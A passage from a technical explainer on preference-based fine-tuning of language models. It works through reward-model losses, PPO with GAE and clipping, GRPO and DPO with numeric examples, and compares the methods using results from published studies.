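| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When the reward model scores the better response 3 points higher, a flipped label produces a gradient about 20 times as large as a correct label does, so a few flipped labels can keep the rewards of an easy pair too close together.

The loss treats every label as evidence about one hidden reward function. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that this assumes a numerical score can express what users want, a neural network can approximate that score, and people's feedback depends on the score in a known way. The first assumption is doubtful for contested labels, because two annotators with different tastes don't share a reward function.

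A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 labelled pairs, so the earlier ranking of the necklace answers (B, D, A, C) gives six. One misplaced response can mislabel several pairs. If B really is the best answer and a tired annotator puts it last, that flips three of the six labels.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch and averaging their losses, so that each response contributes to only one update. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine, with 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The method also takes less compute, because the network scores each response once instead of eight times.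 Lambert reports that developers usually train a reward model for only one pass through the data, also to avoid overfitting.

The Plackett–Luce model handles a whole ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the remaining responses. If the rewards of B, D, A and C are 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the three choices have probabilities of 41%, 52% and 67%. Their product, 14.5%, is the probability of the full ranking, and the loss is its negative logarithm. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

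*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses both approaches, and Lambert notes that Starling, an early group of open models, used the version for whole rankings. The paper evaluates a fitted reward by the performance of a policy trained on it, since the reward is meant for training a policy. Most developers start with a test that takes less compute, measuring the share of unseen human choices that the reward model predicts correctly.

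On that test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other annotators. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If most disagreements are mistakes, a reward model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. By the formula in the previous section, 72.6% agreement implies an error rate of about 16% per annotator, so a perfect reward model would match their labels 84% of the time. On this assumption, a model that scores 72.4% makes roughly as many mistakes as one annotator. If the disagreements are matters of taste, the highest achievable score is lower.

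### Learning from ratings

With ratings, developers train the network to predict the rating y directly. The loss is the squared error, (r − y)², where r is the predicted score. If an annotator gives the short necklace answer 4 and the model predicts 3.4, the loss is 0.36 and the gradient update raises the prediction. Training doesn't require a second response for comparison, and a predicted score can be interpreted on its own because the labels fix its range.

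When several people rate the same response, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of their ratings. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 therefore give the same target as three ratings of 4. If half the annotators rate a response 5 and the other half rate it 1, the target is 3, even though nobody gave that score.

Squared error also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that a 4 means the same from every annotator and on every prompt. Developers can relax the assumption about annotators by normalising each person's ratings, which means subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a strict annotator averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a lenient one averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 4 from the first and a 4.5 from the second both become +1. This works only if the two saw responses of similar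 quality. An annotator who received worse responses will look strict, and normalising will erase a real difference in quality.

### The same data, trained both ways

Comparing the two methods is hard because most datasets contain only ratings or only comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to the ratings in HelpSteer2. After rating both responses to a prompt, annotators marked one as slightly better, better or much better. They could declare both invalid but could not call a tie.

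For each pair, the researchers averaged the three judgements closest together. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing dissenting judgements raises agreement by construction, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The filtering probably also removed many contested pairs, leaving clearer cases for the comparison below.

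They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require the model to score a better response above a worse one. The overall score is the average of four category scores. "Weighted" in the table means they multiplied the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
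|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression beat ordinary Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, but most of the gap disappeared when the comparison labels also recorded how strongly annotators preferred a response. The remaining 0.3 points would be about nine tasks if every task counted equally, which is too few to justify choosing one method over the other. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second gave the best result. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information that one format records and the other misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred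 one of them 45.5% of the time.

The study tests training methods well but label formats less well, because the same people rated the responses and then compared them in one task, and the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.90. When Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, the ratings and comparisons conflicted for 59% of pairs. Separately collected ratings and comparisons might therefore produce reward models that differ more than the ones in this study.

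*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win. Across five random seeds, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, two public collections of rated responses. The tests used an existing reward model as the standard of quality, so the result may not carry over to human judgement.

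The quality of the labels seems to matter more than any of these choices. In earlier results that Wang and colleagues cite, reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat category when trained on any of three older datasets, and above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. Guessing gives 50%. The loss functions in the table differ by at most about five points in that category.

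The two kinds of reward model also suit different uses. Regression scores stay close to the original rating scale (0 to 4 in HelpSteer2), so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no such scale, and the best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. PPO can use them, although an arbitrary zero point can make training less stable. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their rewards so that answers written by annotators averaged zero.

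### One round of PPO

PPO uses four networks. Two of them change during training: the policy and a value network, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will go on to earn. The reward model and the reference model stay frozen. A round of training has five steps:

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty.
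4. It uses the value network's predictions to calculate an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better the response turned out than expected at that point.
5. It updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and updates the value network to predict better.

The penalty in step 3 is β times log(π(token) / π_ref(token)), applied at each token. Suppose the reward model scores a response 1.2, the log ratios of its tokens add up to 8, and β is 0.05. The penalty is 0.4, which leaves a net reward of 0.8. The sum of the log ratios can be negative for a single response, if the reference model gives that response a higher probability than the policy does. Averaged over many responses from the policy, this sum estimates the KL divergence.

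Step 4 is needed because the reward model gives one score to a response that may contain hundreds of tokens, and that score doesn't show which tokens helped. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as a series of decisions in which each token is an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 in the early Llama models.

For example, a three-token response might receive a net reward of 0.8, all of it at the end. The value network predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The simplest advantage estimate is the final reward minus the prediction before each token, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This estimate is noisy because the final reward also depends on how the later tokens happen to be sampled. Another estimate uses only the change in prediction after each token, with the final reward replacing the prediction after the last one, which gives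 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. These estimates are less noisy, but they are wrong wherever the value network is wrong.

PPO usually blends the two with a method called Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE):

δ_t = reward_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_(t+1) + λ²·δ_(t+2) + …

V_t is the value network's prediction before token t, and is zero after the last token. With λ at 1, the formula gives the simple version, and with λ at 0, it uses only the change after one token. At 0.95, a common setting, the three advantages are 0.29, 0.09 and 0.20. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives later rewards less weight, but Lambert says language-model training almost never does this, since the score applies to the whole response.

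### The clipped update

Generating text is slow, so developers typically take between one and four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(token) / π_old(token), where π_old is the policy as it was when it generated the batch. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A)

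where A is the advantage, c is the clip range, often 0.2, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c to the nearest end of it.

Suppose earlier steps on the batch have made a token 30% more probable, so ρ is 1.3. If its advantage is +2, the first term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays the same if ρ rises further, so the gradient from this token is zero and no longer pushes its probability up.

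If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the minimum is −2.6. This is the unclipped term, which still depends on ρ, so the gradient lowers the token's probability. This corrects the policy, because the token has become more probable although it did worse than expected.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
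| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises its probability |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

Clipping is not a hard limit, since updates for other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability. Unlike the KL penalty, it restrains change only from the policy that generated the latest batch, and this baseline resets each round. A policy can therefore stay within the clip range in every round and still end up far from the reference model after a thousand rounds.

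### Settings that matter

PPO has many settings, and a bad combination can leave the policy worse than before training. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes. First they normalised the advantages, which usually means rescaling them to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Next they used much larger batches. Finally they updated the reference model as a moving average of the policy, so that it slowly followed the policy.

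The table gives their results on dialogue and on three levels of programming problems. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue, and the programming figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
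| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The programming rewards came from running test cases, so label noise cannot explain why basic PPO halved the score on introductory problems. A team whose PPO run fails should check the optimiser before blaming its annotators. On dialogue, basic PPO already achieved most of the gain. The table adds the changes cumulatively, so it doesn't show what each would do alone.

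When the reference model moves with the policy, the KL penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model, so it protects less against errors in the reward model. This is a drawback when the reward comes from human labels, but it matters much less with test cases.

Several other choices appear in most implementations:

| Setting | Common choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β | Fixed, often chosen by search | Too low allows drift; too high prevents learning |
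| Starting point of the value network | A copy of the reward model | It can already judge responses |
| Scale of the rewards | Average 0, standard deviation 1 | Keeps the size of updates stable |
| Unfinished responses | A fixed penalty in place of a score | The reward model saw only complete responses |
| Extra pretraining text | Optional | Limits losses on other tasks |

The best β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective as halving β. A value from one project may therefore not suit another. Wang and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 in two successive rounds of PPO.

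Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text because PPO had made their model worse on public language benchmarks. The added text had little effect on how often annotators preferred the model's answers.

### Signs of failure

The average reward nearly always rises during PPO, because the algorithm maximises it. If the reward rises while people, or a judge that played no part in training, find that the responses are getting worse, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. This problem is known as over-optimisation, and Xu and colleagues note that it often produces wrong or needlessly complicated answers. Developers can catch it by saving copies of the policy at intervals and comparing their responses with the SFT model's. A second reward model is a cheaper check, but a weak one if it learned from similar labels and shares the same biases.

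Another warning sign is a KL that keeps climbing while the reward barely changes, which suggests that β is too low or the learning rate too high. Some increase is normal, since the policy has to change to improve. Early implementations adjusted β automatically to hold the KL near a target. According to Lambert, most current ones keep β fixed, so the drift continues unless someone notices and intervenes.

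Responses also tend to get longer, since reward models often give longer responses higher scores. If responses reach the maximum length, the reward model must score truncated text, which was absent from its training data, and its scores become unpredictable. The usual remedy is to score only the responses that end properly and penalise the rest.

Growing length doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, using the same reward model. The average answer grew from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with PPO and 2,200 with REINFORCE. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that adjusts for length, the REINFORCE model scored 57.6%, against 43.8% for the PPO model and 38.1% for the starting model. GPT-4-Turbo judged these answers, so people might have found less of an improvement.

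### Replacing the value network with a group average

REINFORCE, run without a value network, did better than PPO in that comparison. Wang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and calculated each response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other three. On Arena Hard, another test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, this raised the score from 55.7 to 85.0, while PPO reached 58.6. They suspect that errors in PPO's value network caused the gap. That is plausible, but poor tuning could also explain part of it, since PPO's results depended strongly on its settings in Xu and colleagues' tests.

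Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, combines a group average with PPO's clipping. For response i in a group, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and every token in the response gets the same value. If four responses to the necklace prompt have rewards of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.57. The advantages are 1.14, 0.62, −0.26 and −1.50. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, where PPO subtracts it from the reward. Dropping the value network saves the memory for an extra large model, but GRPO needs several responses to every prompt.

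Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be exactly the same if the four rewards were a hundred times closer together, at 0.012, 0.009, 0.004 and −0.003. With a learned reward model, such small differences are probably meaningless, yet GRPO would train on them as strongly as on the larger ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so nearly equal rewards produce only small updates.

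GRPO has become a common choice where a program can check the answer. Lambert's November 2026 edition describes it as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, and covers two successors designed for very large models. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO changes the clipping so that no token loses its gradient completely. GRPO has also spread to preference training, as in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe. PPO is still used, though, including for the RLVR stage of the OLMo models mentioned earlier. Lambert thinks developers can tune many of these algorithms to suit a given task.

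Copying training settings from reasoning work can be risky. Lambert notes that many reasoning projects turn off the KL penalty, which is safer with a rule-based checker than with a learned reward model.

GRPO relies on human labels as much as PPO does whenever its rewards come from a learned model. Subtracting the group average cancels any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally, such as scoring every recipe three points too high, but not errors that differ between responses. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, the longest answer in each group tends to get a positive advantage, whichever algorithm makes the update.

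The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained largely with checkable rewards, but its final stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. Such reward models can clearly favour one response even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one by regression on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the winner and 1.22 points where their preferences diverged.

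## Training on the comparisons directly with DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO but uses algebra to remove the separate reward model. Developers can then minimise a loss on the preference pairs, much as in supervised training.

### From the objective to the loss

For any reward function r, the objective has a known best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 and β at 1, the products are 1.66 and 0.75, so the better response has a probability of 1.66 / (1.66 + 0.75), or 69%.

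No other policy can do better, because the objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

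r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a preference pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, and β log Z(x) cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, gives the margin

m = β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

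where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, but with implicit rewards in place of a second network's scores.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution loses no generality. Any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

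### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and one-twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

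The gradient is

∇L = −β · (1 − σ(m)) · (∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x))

A training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight of 1 − σ(m), which is 0.38 for the example pair. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. If the example pair's label were flipped, its margin would be −0.5, its loss 0.97 and its weight 0.62. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

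A small β turns large changes in probability into small differences in reward. In the example, the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 148, yet the implicit rewards predict that only 62% of people would choose the first. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the policy to widen the margin, even when the label is wrong or contested.

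### When the chosen response loses probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 for the chosen response and −9 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the chosen response is 55 times less probable than it was under the reference model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The probability that the chosen responses lose moves to other responses.

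To see which ones gain, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and that have one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer, before and at its lowest | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
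| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The third row is harmless, since lowercase "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the first row, the model learned to prefer "No" to "Never" and ended up agreeing with the statement.

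Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that represent tokens in a language model. The model scores a possible next token by comparing the token's vector with an internal summary of the text so far. The DPO update moves that summary towards the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". Much of what the two vectors share, including whatever represents disagreement, cancels out, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes". For longer responses, they derive a similarity score for each pair from the model's internal states, and pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement.

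The damage can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after it was trained to refuse unsafe prompts. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses also fall on test data, and that the usual ways of building preference datasets tend to produce pairs of similar responses. Developers should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen responses during training as well as the margin.

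The policy should make both responses in a pair less likely if both are bad, but the pair alone doesn't show whether they are, as Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Displacement depends on the training setup. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran DPO on maths answers that they kept resampling from the policy, the chosen answers lost little probability and adding a supervised term didn't help.

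### Falling loss without a corrected order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response in a preference pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Openly available models tuned with RLHF or DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The table gives results for one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, where guessing would score 50%. The last column is the median accuracy, over a range of β values, that perfect optimisation would reach without the length adjustment.

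| Model | Ranking accuracy | Adjusted for length | Perfect optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

These models may not have trained on the data in the test, so Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO themselves and tested them on the training pairs. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between assistant responses. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

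This is because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Let c be the log of how many times more probable the reference model makes the rejected response than the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the margin exceeds βc, or equivalently when the loss is below −log σ(βc). With c at 5 and β at 0.1, that threshold is a loss of 0.47. At that loss, the two responses in the pair worked through above would be equally probable, after a 148-fold change in their odds. With c at 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

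c is often that large when responses differ in length, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Suppose the reference model's log-probability averages −1 per word. If the annotator preferred the 356-word answer to the necklace question over the 53-word one, c would be about 303, and no realistic amount of training would make the longer answer more probable than the shorter one. Training wouldn't need to do this, because a user who likes detailed answers wants the policy to write one and doesn't care whether it would reproduce that exact text. Length probably explains why the unadjusted scores fall below 50%, since annotators tend to choose longer responses, but the adjusted scores are still close to chance.

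Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A team that chose its final model by loss or ranking accuracy could therefore pick one that writes worse answers than an earlier version.

### Turning ratings and rankings into DPO data

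The standard DPO loss doesn't use ratings, so developers first turn rated responses into pairs. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, rated by GPT-4, and its widely used binarised version keeps one chosen and one rejected response. Lanchantin and colleagues instead pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents for research tasks, pairs each of the top two attempts at a task with each of the bottom two, producing about 21,000 pairs.

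Each of these methods discards the size of the rating gap. If four responses are rated 5, 4, 4 and 1, the loss treats "5 over 4" the same as "5 over 1". The two responses rated 4 can't be paired with each other. The loss also treats a pair rated 2 and 1 like a pair rated 5 and 4, so DPO will push the policy towards a poor response whenever that response was rated above a worse one. Pairing the best with the worst at least avoids the one-point gaps that are no bigger than the usual disagreement between raters. Some newer losses, including three from Viano and colleagues, use the rating gap as well as the order.

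A full ranking fits DPO more naturally, because the Plackett–Luce formula from the previous section also works with implicit rewards. Z(x) appears in every term and cancels. With β at 0.1, log-ratios of 12, 9, 4 and −3 for the necklace answers B, D, A and C give rewards of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. The ranking's probability is again 14.5%, so the loss is 1.93. Unlike training on only the best and worst answers, training on the full ranking also teaches the policy how the middle two compare with each other and with the best and worst.

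*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other losses for rankings, RRHF and PRO. Both use the policy's average log-probability per token and leave out the reference model. RRHF penalises the policy for putting two responses in the wrong order, while PRO uses a version of the Plackett–Luce formula. In a test by Xu and colleagues on HH-RLHF, RRHF scored 0.523 and PRO scored 0.529, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model. However, HH-RLHF contains only pairs, so the test is weak evidence about the value of full rankings.

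More pairs do not necessarily help. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct maths answer with every incorrect one from the same batch of samples, and found no substantial gain over one random pair per problem. Maths answers are only right or wrong, so the extra pairs carried no information about degrees of quality, whereas extra pairs from a human ranking might.

### Training without new responses

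| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | Policy, reference model |
| Text generation during training | In every round | None |
| Prompts without labels | Usable, because the reward model scores the responses | Not usable |
| Responses that affect the KL penalty or its equivalent | Those the policy currently writes | Those in the dataset |

DPO needs less compute than PPO and has fewer settings to tune, but it depends more on which responses the dataset contains. Its derivation assumes enough comparisons to determine the relative reward of every response that matters. Real datasets cover very few of these responses, and the loss doesn't directly control the probabilities the model assigns to the rest.

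Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero.

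| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO policy in the table gives 90% of its probability to a response that appears in none of the comparisons. PPO can't reach this policy because the reference model gives that response zero probability, which makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach through a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises it.

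The example shows what the loss permits, not necessarily what training produces. PPO's policy has an equally low DPO loss, and a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. But Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. The reward model also gave high scores to some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

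The usual precaution is to start from a model that already writes responses like those in the dataset. When other models wrote the responses, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen ones and used the result as the reference model. Xu and colleagues tested a similar step on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. With DPO alone, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful.

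### How DPO compares with PPO and its relatives

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that DPO did worse than PPO. Their iterative version of DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the policy and labels them with a reward model or, for programming, with test cases.

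| Method | Dialogue score | Safe responses | Introductory programming | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The PPO model was also more helpful than either DPO model on the safety data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

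On dialogue, even Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO beat both kinds of DPO, so careful tuning doesn't explain PPO's advantage there. Tuning does explain its advantage on introductory programming, where the basic version did far worse than iterative DPO. DPO's score of zero on competitive programming looks like a breakdown in training, because the model was producing meaningless fragments of code. The model was trained on pairs of programs from the dataset, which may have been quite unlike what it would write itself.

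*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and training with a reward model perform equally well if both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough. If only the policy is too limited, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO, because it finds the best policy that the network can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it learns from the preferences without relying on a poor reward model. Small experiments with GPT-2 matched these predictions. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO won in 2023 because PPO had a weak reward model, and that PPO won in Xu and colleagues' programming tests because test cases gave it a near-perfect reward. This fits the results, though they proposed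 it after the results were known.

They also argue that DPO needs more data. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a DPO policy has to choose each token according to how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, which is a more complicated function to learn. In a simplified two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n for n comparisons, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are roughly 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires an estimator limited to k features, and the guarantee is weaker for an estimator that needs less computation. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit reward model also did better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

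More recent work suggests that much of DPO's disadvantage comes from training on old responses. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they sampled new responses from the latest policy. A rule-based checker scored the maths answers, and one fixed reward model scored the general answers. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
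|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses sampled once | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Within each task, the labels came from the same source in every row, so the large gap between the second row and the last three rows suggests that the age of the responses matters. With fresh responses, DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. But DPO with fresh responses needs something to score them, so it loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. On general prompts, the reward model's length bias also made responses longer. The study used only one starting model.

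*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of losses, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a variant of GRPO scored 58.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored slightly higher than the GRPO variant, at 34.0% against 32.5%. Li did not run the GRPO variant on the two larger models, so its nine-point advantage over DPO applies to only one model size.

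Li also trained models with 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, running each version five times. None of the alternatives was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9% against 49.8% for standard DPO. That difference could still be real, because five runs are too few to detect modest gains after such a strict correction. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over length, was significantly worse than standard DPO at 38.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO had the best score of the five methods Li tested, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO.

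The methods performed almost equally on other tests. Five methods that were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model were 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set of problems. Some of the GSM8K gap came from whether models put their answers in the expected format. Li's training data came from maths problems with known answers, so we can't tell from these results which loss works best with human preferences or with incorrect labels.

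## How wrong and contested labels change what is learned

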